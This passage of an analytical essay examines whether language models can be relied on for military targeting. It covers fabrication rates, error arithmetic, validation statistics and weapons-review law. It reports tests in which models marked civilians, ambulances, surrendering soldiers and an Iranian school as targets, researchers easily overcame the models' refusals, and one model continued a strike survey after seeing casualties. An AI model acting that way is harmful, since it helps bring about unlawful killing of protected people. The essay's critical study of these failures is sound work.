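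Staff would more often give the model documents and ask about them. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, tested 35 open-weight models on this kind of work in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the right answers were certain. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer had to be a fabrication.

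With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated answers on 1.19 per cent of questions about things absent from the documents, and other good models did so on 5 to 7 per cent. At 200,000 tokens, or several hundred pages, every model tested fabricated on more than 10 per cent. Finding facts and not inventing them were also separate abilities. One large model, Qwen3 235B, answered about 90 per cent of all questions correctly but fabricated on more than 20 per cent of those about absent things. An army that tested only whether a model could find what was in the file would miss these fabrications.

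Roig's 35 models don't include the leading closed ones, and only 11 took the longest test. On the other hand, the test documents were generated from templates and are much tidier than intercepted phone calls. Closed models also struggled in *HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately hard set of 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and in more than 30 per cent with it.

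### When is a belief good enough to kill on?

Someone who kills deliberately in war needs a justified belief that the target is liable to attack. A person is liable if they have lost the protection that civilians have, and a building is liable if it is a military objective. A true belief isn't enough. An officer who picks a house by tossing a coin does wrong even if it happens to contain rockets, because he gambled with the lives of whoever might have been inside. The belief doesn't have to be certain, since almost nobody in a war has certainty.

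An officer who has never seen the warehouse must rely on reports. That is reasonable if he knows how reliable such reports are, or if he or a colleague has checked this one against its source. A radar with a tested error rate meets the first condition. A tip from an unknown informant meets neither until someone checks it, for example by filming the rocket parts with a drone.

Fabrication undermines the first condition for a language model's statements because its rate is unknown, not merely above zero. If a model were known to fabricate in exactly 1 per cent of such statements, a commander could decide whether that was good enough. But in Roig's tests the lowest fabrication rate among the models rose from about 1 per cent to over 10 per cent as the documents got longer, and the models differed by much more than that. A rate from a civilian test is therefore a poor guide to how often a model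 will fabricate when it merges intercepts about a warehouse.

An officer who has two minutes to review a file that draws on fifteen documents won't open most of them. If he has neither a known error rate nor time to check, and the case for the strike rests on what the model wrote, his belief that the building is a military target isn't justified. Ordering the strike is then wrong even if the building turns out to contain rockets.

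A defender may reply that no commander relies on the model alone. If a drone video, a defector and an intercept all point to the same building, they may justify the strike without the model. That is a good reply when staff have examined the three sources themselves. It is much weaker if they know the sources only from the model's summary, because the model could have fabricated the agreement.

### Is the output indifferent to truth?

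Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, make a more sweeping criticism in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A Language Log blog post about the paper, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes his definition, in which a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may even say something true. Hicks and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot be concerned with truth, and that their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They think the word matters because it shapes how policymakers understand the technology. "Hallucination" suggests an occasional lapse in something that normally perceives the world, whereas a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

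One reply is that misrepresenting what one is doing requires an intention, and software has none. Hicks and colleagues partly concede this. They write, in a sentence that their published *Correction* (2024) amends, that they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions. The charge may better fit people, such as a contractor who presents generated text as an intelligence assessment.

The output also has some connection with truth, since developers reward correct answers in training and models carry internal signals that track accuracy. More importantly, indifference to truth can't by itself make a model unfit for targeting. A thermometer is indifferent to truth too, and people reasonably rely on it because they know how its reading depends on the temperature. But that indifference does remove one ordinary reason for trust. A conscientious analyst who is unsure will usually tell her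 commander, because she cares whether the building is a depot. With software, the commander can get that reassurance only from its measured behaviour.

### A thousand target files

Small error rates add up when a file contains many claims. Suppose, for illustration, that a model contributes 10 claims to each of 1,000 target files, and that each claim independently has a 1 per cent chance of being false. The chance that all 10 claims in a file are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent, so about 96 files would contain at least one false claim. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would reduce that to about 10 files, and a rate of 5 per cent would raise it to about 401.

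Most of the false claims might be harmless, such as a wrong date for a delivery. If one in twenty concerned what the building was for or who was inside it, that would be about five of the 100. Artificial Analysis applies a stricter standard in one test of legal work, where a document with a single material fabrication gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement.

In practice, errors within a file are unlikely to be independent. A model might confuse two buildings at the start, so that all 10 claims describe the wrong one. If errors always affected a whole file like this, and each claim still had a 1 per cent chance of being false, only 10 files would contain errors. An officer who compared the paragraphs in one of those files would find them consistent, even though every claim was false. If no two errors fell in the same file, 100 files would be affected. The total can therefore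 be anywhere from 10 to 100, and assuming independence puts it near the top of that range.

The same error can also appear in many files, for example if a model translates the local word for "mill" as "depot" in every report from one district. In an extreme case, such a fault might have a 1 per cent chance of occurring on any given day and put a false claim in all 1,000 of that day's files when it does. That averages 10 faulty files a day, but staff might see none for months and then 1,000 at once. They could not have predicted this from the previous months' good record, but they would find the problem by checking 20 files that morning.

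Fabricated reports also make up a larger share of the total when the fact being reported is rare. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 targets have a second source, and the model reports all 50 correctly. If it also invents a second source for 1 per cent of the other 950, about 10 of the 60 "confirmed" targets have no second source. At the 5 to 7 per cent that Roig found for good models, roughly as many second sources would be invented as real.

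### Remedies, and the comparison with analysts

Citations would make invented sources easier to catch. If each claim links to a document, software can check that the document exists and contains the quoted words, and an officer can open the most important documents. The software wouldn't detect when a real document doesn't support the claim, and a link provides no justification if nobody opens it.

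Another remedy is retrieval, which means first searching trusted files and giving the model the relevant passages. The *HalluHard* results suggest that searching the web can roughly halve the fabrication rate, although web pages are not the same as an army's own files. Roig's results favour giving the model fewer pages, but a page left out could be the one about the charity in the east half of the warehouse. Even if the model quotes a trusted file accurately, the information may be out of date.

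A second model could check the first. If it missed only 1 per cent of the false claims, the 96 faulty files in the example would fall to about one. But two models trained on much the same text may misread the same word in the same way, and if the second model missed half of the false claims, about 49 faulty files would remain.

Stated uncertainty might be more useful because, even if imperfect, it could show officers which claims to check in the few minutes they have. But if the model ranked claims no better than Khaitan and colleagues found, it would still rate many false claims as safe.

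Defenders can fairly point to falling error rates, including large gains on Artificial Analysis' questions, but progress is uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that don't exist. The rates ran from 3.63 to 5.02 per cent of all packages mentioned. The lowest was about the same as the 3.59 per cent of the best model of 2024. The five included small, cheap models, so this doesn't show that the most capable ones have stopped improving, only that a newer model isn't automatically safer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned and also refused almost a third of the requests, so frequent refusals don't guarantee that the remaining answers are sound.

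Human analysts make mistakes too, but an analyst can usually say which report she read, and her colleagues know how reliable she has been. Twenty analysts also tend to misread different things, while one model used at all twenty desks can repeat the same misreading in every file. Analysts who share an office often share its assumptions, however, which limits this advantage.

The argument from justified belief also applies to people. An officer who orders a strike on an analyst's unchecked hunch acts wrongly, however experienced the analyst is. By the same standard, a model with a low error rate, measured on the same task, would be a better basis for a strike than a tired analyst whose error rate is unknown.

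## How do current models behave when given targeting tasks?

An army can learn a model's error rate on targeting tasks only by giving it such tasks. Armed forces may do this in private, but few results are public. Three public sets of tests, all from October 2025 or later, measured different things and are easy to confuse.

Willingness is whether a model does the task. Accuracy is whether its labels are correct. Lawful judgement is whether, given the right facts, it follows rules such as distinction and proportionality. In the warehouse example, a model might refuse to look for rocket parts, mistake irrigation pipes for them, or identify them correctly but recommend bombing at noon, when the charity's staff are inside. People who worry about terrorists using chatbots care most about willingness, while accuracy and judgement matter more to an army deciding whether to rely on a model.

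### Marking targets in drone images

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, tested 14 models from eight developers for *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The developers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

For the first of three settings, the researchers built a computer-generated battlefield set in eastern Ukraine. It contained trenches, soldiers and armoured vehicles, but also civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. The researchers saved pictures from almost 200 camera positions and asked the models to mark military targets.

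Every model tested marked targets at least some of the time, according to a passage of the study's report quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*. In response to plain requests, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79 per cent of responses, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in 73 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 6 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the models complied straight away. The researchers easily overcame most refusals, and no separate safety filter blocked a request.

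IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* points out that these percentages count responses with at least one target, whether or not the choice was right. They are not error rates, because a correct choice, such as a box around an armoured vehicle, also counts.

Vals AI reports that models "often targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers". NDTV reports that Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and medical staff as targets, as well as 14 civilians in a single scene. The law of war protects all of these people, including soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight.

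Such errors may occur because a model fails to detect that a figure has its hands up. A model may also supply boxes because the request asked for them, much as the models in Roig's tests invented answers about things that were not in their documents. Better image recognition would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

### A school beside a military complex

Another of the three settings used real satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military complex. An American strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The tests don't show that any of these models played a part in the strike. The photographs dated from 2024 and 2025, and a wall had separated the school from the complex for years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military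 Target*.

The researchers gave each model the task 32 times. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 trials (69 per cent), double the rate of any other company's model. Three OpenAI models never marked it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

On plain requests, OpenAI's models never marked the school, but this seems to reflect unwillingness to do the task more than recognition of the school. They mostly refused or returned empty lists, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). Once the researchers had overcome that reluctance, the three models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times out of 32, while Opus 5.5's count hardly changed, at 23.

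Even if the model really never marked the school in 32 trials, that would be weak evidence that it reliably avoids doing so. A model that marked the school 9 per cent of the time, which is an unacceptable error rate for this task, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 32 independent trials without marking it (0.91³² ≈ 0.05).

The scoring also combines two kinds of mistake. A trial counted against a model if its box covered the school or if a point it marked fell inside the building's outline, so a model that mistook the school for a barracks would get the same score as one that drew too large a box around the complex next door. An engineer would want to know which mistake had happened, but either box would put the school inside the target area if an officer accepted it without checking.

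The models in this test had only pictures, whereas staff in a real targeting cell would also have a no-strike list, other intelligence and legal advice. The 69 per cent figure therefore may not predict what would happen in military use. The concern remains, however, because a no-strike list helps only if somebody has entered the school on it and somebody consults it.

### Continuing after seeing the dead

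In the remaining setting, a battlefield survey, a model looked at a long series of drone images and reported whether people were visible. Each time it reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model received a picture of the result. In one version, the model also chose where the drone went next.

Most models continued the task after seeing casualties. In one example Vals AI published, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted an apparent scene with casualties in its written reasoning, then wrote "that's fine, just report". Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused after several steps, CNews reports. In one run, before refusing, Opus 5.5 had helped identify two small children and four adults, either civilians or surrendering soldiers. When it refused, it described its answers as "the confirmation step before strikes on people", according to NDTV.

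A model could have answered every question in this survey correctly by reporting the people in the picture. The wrong lay in how those answers were used, and the survey shows how a larger task can make a harmless-looking answer part of an unlawful killing. An ordinary detector would also have kept reporting people, and nobody would expect it to object. Opus 5.5 did refuse, which a detector could not do, but only after the simulated deaths, so an army would be unwise to count on its refusal as a safeguard.

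### Changes from one version to the next

Models from the same developer can behave very differently. NDTV reported that in the satellite test, 6 per cent of responses from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, contained a target, compared with 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent.

The researchers link Anthropic's change to its new constitution of January 2026, a document that describes how Claude should behave. They say it lacks an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but Opus 5.5 probably differs from Opus 4.5 in many other ways, including how well it reads satellite images, so this explanation remains a guess. NDTV reports that Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer questions about it.

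Whatever the cause, a result for one version of a model is weak evidence of how the next will behave. This matters to an army whose supplier can replace the model in its targeting software, as Palantir says it has done in Maven.

### How far the Vals AI results reach

Vals AI acknowledges that its study was not designed to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful, or how well they would work within American forces' procedures. Most of the drone scenes were synthetic, but the researchers also used some real footage from Ukraine. The marked ambulances and the school are examples of error, but calculating an accuracy rate would also require counting the military targets each model found and missed.

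The researchers had no access to versions of the models tailored for government, and their experiments left out human oversight and legal checks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the evaluation tested Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real operation. The company also said that the examples clearly broke its rules and that today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. EconoTimes reports that, according to Vals AI, general-purpose models were still too slow for live targeting and needed too much computing power to run on board.

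Someone could instead use the models to label large amounts of battlefield footage for training a narrower system. This complicates the comparison between general-purpose and purpose-built tools, because the narrower system could repeat any mistakes in the language model's labels, such as medics labelled as soldiers.

The study's title is about autonomous weapons, but decision-support software also marks and prioritises targets. In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) argues that AI companies' red lines on fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the decision-support tools these companies are helping to build now.

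### Choosing targets in a simulated war

In the Vals AI tests, a model that marked a school might not have recognised it as one. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, removed that uncertainty by giving models a list that clearly labelled every target.

In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries through 14 turns of an air war. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five were on military targets, such as an airbase, and five were on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station or a port. The other five were on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

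Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. For each model, ten simulations were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
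| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Strikes on civilian targets breach the principle of distinction. Strikes on dual-use targets may be lawful, so the last column shows how often a lawyer would have needed to review the strike.

The models chose civilian targets far less often than random choice would have. Each simulation involved 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns, and picking at random would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets. Even Llama 3.1 made fewer than four. But sparing most civilian targets does not make it legal to strike the others.

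The averages also don't show how the strikes clustered. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 27 in all, but these occurred in only five of its 30 simulations, roughly five in each. The other two models also averaged about five per affected simulation. The models seem to have differed mainly in how many of their simulations included civilian strikes, and less in the number of strikes in each of those simulations.

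Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on past incidents, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are rough and serve only for comparison, but the increase appeared in all three models, and a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed it.

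Drinkall concludes that the choice of model mattered more than the region. The results support this for civilian strikes. Gemini 2.5 made about a quarter as many as Llama 3.1, and the region had no detectable effect. GPT-4o's count did not differ clearly from either. For strikes on dual-use targets, such as ports and railway stations, there was no significant difference between the models, but there were some between regions. Gemini 2.5 chose 1.8 times as many of these strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

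The design probably encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes, as Drinkall acknowledges. No people played the same scenario, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. The models acted as national leaders, which is a very different task from drafting a file on one warehouse. All three models are also out of date. OpenAI has moved on to the GPT-6 models that Vals AI tested, Google has moved on to Gemini 4, and Meta has replaced Llama 3.1. We can't infer from these results how their successors would behave, but the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 is a reason not to assume that newer models are more cautious.

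### Finding people and places

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) examines how useful the company's models and some of its rivals' models would be to people who misuse them for surveillance or weapons work.

Some results support the defenders' claims about speed. In one test, models had to work out which social-media accounts belonged to the same person and sort the people into categories. A typical sample was about 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced its assessment in about 11 minutes. However, the posts were synthetic, and Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare models, not as a measure of how they would perform on real material.

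In another test, models estimated where 6,000 photographs were taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best players of a competitive location-guessing game on a similar task. Anthropic describes the leading models as approaching superhuman ability at this task.

Mythos Preview came within one kilometre of the correct location for only 23.7 per cent of the photographs. Even a one-kilometre error would be far too large for a strike on one of three similar roofs in a street. A model can therefore outperform people at a task and still do it too poorly for a strike, because the required precision depends on what the strike would destroy.

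One of the errors resembles the confusion between "the old mill store" and "the depot". When shown a pub in Cape Town, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington and Opus 5 answered Melbourne, while Mythos 5 correctly answered Cape Town.

When models estimated people's home locations from a week of their posts, at least one model came within a kilometre for 135 people, or 8 per cent. Anthropic judged 23 of these to be mostly lucky guesses. An officer who saw only the location could not have told a lucky guess from a sound inference.

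Anthropic also had models write guidance software for drones, which it tested only in simulation. Opus 5 did best, with hits on 20 per cent of launches across all settings, but no model could reliably handle the hardest settings. The Mythos models did worse than Opus 5 on this task, though they were better at working out where photographs were taken. So even within one company's range, the best model for one step of the kill chain may not be the best for another. Anthropic says its location tests do not closely resemble locating a battlefield target in near-real time.

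### Willing, accurate and lawful

A high willingness to help with targeting tasks counts against a model when the user is an anonymous member of the public, but not when the user is an army with a lawful purpose, which would consider a tool unreliable if it stopped halfway through a task. But if users can easily overcome a model's refusals, the army can't treat the model's compliance as a sign that the request was proper.

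Public tests give good reason to doubt the models' accuracy, but they don't provide a usable error rate. An officer who receives a marked satellite image doesn't know how often such marks are wrong on similar imagery, so he has to check the mark against other evidence.

Models' legal judgement has been tested the least. Drinkall's models chose among labelled targets, and none of the three sets of tests asked a model to judge whether an attack would be proportionate. Mavi and colleagues had earlier given models unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals, but Drinkall argues that this isn't enough because many real decisions fall in a grey area. A model could refuse every order to bomb a hospital and still badly underestimate how many people would be in a railway station during the evening rush hour.

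Military data, further training and human review may prevent or catch many of these errors, and defenders can point out that nobody proposes to use an unmodified commercial model alone. Anyone who claims that the complete system works still needs results from that system, and each error that reviewers have to catch takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that it was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence and declined to comment on the report.

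## Can a general-purpose model be validated for targeting?

Outsiders who test commercial models can find mistakes, but an army needs to know how often its complete system makes them in the army's own work. Engineers find this out through validation, which means gathering evidence that a system does a stated job well enough under the conditions of its use. Verification is a separate check of whether the system meets its specification. An altimeter that shows height to the nearest metre, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if pilots can't read it in bright sunlight. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that dangerous military equipment has long had to pass both, and that the AI industry now offers weaker substitutes.

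Validating a model requires a defined task, defined conditions and test cases that represent those conditions. Somebody also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. This is manageable for a detector that counts lorries in a warehouse yard. The task is to draw a box around every lorry in daylight video from one type of drone, over one region, in summer. Testers can mark the lorries by hand in several thousand new images and count the detector's misses. A commander might accept one miss in fifty. A good result would support using the detector for that job, though not at night or in snow.

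### Why an open-ended model is harder to test

An analyst can ask a language model for almost anything, and the model can fail in different ways when it translates an intercept, decides whether "the old mill store" and "the depot" are the same building, or ranks forty sites. US Transportation Command's staff built about 33 tools inside Maven in two weeks. A targeting cell that did the same would have about 33 tasks to validate. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle for use on any road, sea or sky.

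The conditions are also hard to specify. Roig found that fabrication rates rose steeply as documents got longer, so an officer can infer little about performance on three hundred pages from a good result on ten. The dialect, the wording of the request and the number of unreliable informants could matter as much.

Representative tests need cases with known answers, but for many past strikes the attackers never learned what was in the building. The answer is known mainly where troops later captured the site or investigators visited it, and such sites may differ from the rest. In exercises, the answers are certain, but the people playing the enemy may not hide things as a real enemy would. Success on familiar cases is also poor evidence about unfamiliar ones, and wars produce many unfamiliar cases. Khlaaf and Myers West make the stronger claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside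 their training data. That now looks too strong, since Khaitan and colleagues had a model solve geometry problems that were still open, but the weaker claim is enough for Khlaaf and Myers West's argument.

Failure is also difficult to define for a model that writes target files. An object detector either finds a lorry or misses it, but a target file can mislead a commander even if every sentence in it is true, for example by omitting that a charity uses the east half of a warehouse. Two experienced officers might disagree about whether that omission was a failure or a reasonable choice in a one-page summary.

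### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

The engineer Chauncey Starr recommended limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West use his work to distinguish estimating a risk, which is the job of engineers, from deciding how much of it to accept, which in a democracy is the job of the public and its representatives. They argue that no government has held a debate about how much risk to accept from AI, so the companies that sell the models have set the standard themselves.

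This is a fair criticism, but public debate would solve only part of the problem. Unlike people who live near a reactor, who can vote on its safety rules, the people who live near the warehouse are citizens of the country under attack and cannot vote for the attacker's parliament. The law of war protects them through the duties of precaution and proportionality, but neither duty sets a numerical threshold.

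An obvious standard is that the model should make no more mistakes than the staff it assists. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably. Their objection holds for average error rates. A model and a team of analysts might both get 1 per cent of files wrong over a year, while the model makes all its mistakes in one week, after an update. But this is a reason to extend the comparison with people to the pattern and severity of mistakes, rather than to drop it.

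### Scores on exams and coding tests

Developers usually advertise a new model with its scores on exams, programming tasks and puzzles. These scores are a poor basis for approving a targeting tool, although a low score can be a useful warning, since a model that can't follow a long document in an exam probably can't follow an intelligence file. An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it and isn't written to deceive, whereas an intelligence file has gaps and some of its sources may be lying. Exams also treat most mistakes as equal, but in a target file a wrong delivery date may not matter, while misidentifying a building could kill a family.

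A model that is good at one task can be bad at a closely related one, as Roig's tests showed with finding facts and avoiding invented ones. An army therefore has little reason to assume that a model that scores well on a law exam will also do well at assessing a warehouse as a possible target.

Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or mistaken output. This helps find faults, but the testers' success rate doesn't show how many ordinary files will contain an error, because they choose difficult cases on purpose. Khlaaf and Myers West object that such exercises lack a defined context of use, which a military test would need.

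They make a similar complaint about the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. AI companies have used the term for much broader claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". A targeting officer can't use such a claim to estimate how often the model will mistranslate a street name.

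### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an army has settled the task, the conditions and the definition of failure, and wants fewer than one faulty file in 1,000. Testers run *n* independent cases and the model makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have made the clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small failure rates ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the highest rate still compatible with the result is about

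*p* = 3/*n*.

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. With one failure, the requirement rises to roughly 4,700 trials, and with two, to about 6,300.

Khlaaf and Myers West reprint a scale of safety integrity levels, which engineers use for protective equipment such as emergency shut-off valves. The last column of the table below applies the 3/*n* rule to the upper end of each range.

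| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

This scale was not designed for target files, but it helps put fabrication rates in perspective. The lowest rate Roig found, 1.19 per cent on one kind of question, would fall in its bottom level.

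A good system can also fail the test. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the rate the army allows, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 28,500. Testers who expect an occasional failure should plan a larger test in advance, because extending a test only after a bad result makes the test too easy to pass.

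The rule holds only if the trials are independent and representative. Suppose the 3,000 files come from 60 districts, each with its own dialect, and the model either understands a dialect or doesn't. The test then provides little more evidence than 60 trials would, and 60 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 5 per cent. Or suppose that only 30 of the 3,000 buildings have civilians in them. A model that never mentioned civilians would be right about the other 2,970, so only the 30 test whether it misses people. No misses among those 30 would support a miss rate below about 10 per cent. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 buildings with civilians inside.

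Testing many versions also makes it more likely that an unsuitable one will pass by luck. If a unit tests 20 unsuitable combinations of model and instructions, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The usual remedy is to keep a final set of cases hidden and use it once, on the version already chosen.

The Pentagon can afford such tests, so cost is not a convincing reason to skip them. Anthropic could use 6,000 photographs in its location test because software can measure the distance between a guess and the right answer. People would have to grade target files, but at half an hour each, 3,000 files would take 1,500 hours, or about ten people working for a month. The Pentagon could also run a model in parallel with its staff and let nobody act on the output. At the Iran campaign's average pace of about 340 targets a day,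 the model would have produced 3,000 files in nine days. The more serious obstacle is that finding out which files were wrong would have taken much longer.

### When the model changes

The 3,000 trials tested one version of the model. If the developer retrains it, the old result gives some idea of what to expect, but the 3/*n* limit no longer applies. The change could be large, as it was between two versions of Claude Opus in the Vals AI tests. New instructions, a new search tool or a different way of splitting documents into passages can also change the output, even if the model stays the same.

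Validating a new version of a model takes less work than the first validation because the testers already have cases with known answers. They can reuse these cases as long as neither the developer nor the unit has tuned the new version on them. Somebody must still read the new answers, and the cases slowly go out of date as the enemy changes its habits.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes validation harder. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the strategy calls for vendor arrangements that let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. To finish 3,000 trials in that time, testers would have to complete 100 a day. They could do so if the cases and markers were ready in advance, but not if they had to assemble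 the cases first. The provision concerns how quickly vendors can deliver, and doesn't oblige a targeting cell to switch models every month. But a department that measures its offices by speed of deployment gives them a reason to switch before the tests are done.

A later order could make validation easier. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires that no company be able to materially modify an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is mainly meant to keep control away from suppliers, but it would also let testers keep a version unchanged while they examine it.

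### Does a weapons review cover this software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review new weapons.

A missile clearly needs such a review. The article also covers methods of warfare, and a force that relies on generated text to decide which buildings to hit has arguably adopted a new method. An army could instead class a language model that drafts target files as office software, like a word processor, because it doesn't strike anything itself. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, at least where the text affects the choice of target. But a review would not validate the model, because a lawyer can decide that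 a tool is lawful if staff check its output without the lawyer knowing how often that output is wrong.

How much scrutiny a product gets can depend heavily on whether officials call it a weapon. In September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone equipment that asks for legal reviews of such weapons within 10 days and exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy. The memorandum doesn't apply to targeting software. If the Pentagon extended the same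 approach to it, the services could repeat a safety review for a new model version in the same use only if the new version counted as a material change that created new risk. The evidence above supports counting it as a material change.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American policy in this area is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It sets requirements for testing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and for people's ability to step in when one behaves in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Lawfare, a website on national security law, explains that the directive only determines when a system is autonomous enough to need an extra formal review before development, although many people think it bans certain weapons.

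That review may be rare. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of it if there is an urgent military need.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find, identify or prioritise possible targets for an operator, so it covers software that does this inside a missile launcher. It is much less clear whether it covers a separate product such as Maven, which passes information to people who then use many different weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) prefers an update to a complete rewrite, but it also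 starts from disagreement about what "autonomous weapon" means. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists platforms that assist with targeting and decision support among the systems that armed forces have deployed faster than regulators have adapted.

Senior officials may review a drone that chooses between two tanks but not a model that helps put 1,000 buildings on a target list, although the model's mistakes could kill more people. One defence of this distinction is that a person reviews the list before any strike, but this assumes that the person catches the model's errors. Only a test of the person and the model together could show how many errors the person catches.

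In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that falls in early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what would reduce the risks if a hasty revision shortened testing and validation. He also worried about commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). A Senate committee has approved detailed rules on military AI, and a House committee has approved a version that leaves more to the Pentagon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the path to final passage as uncertain.

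### Test offices and the pressure for speed

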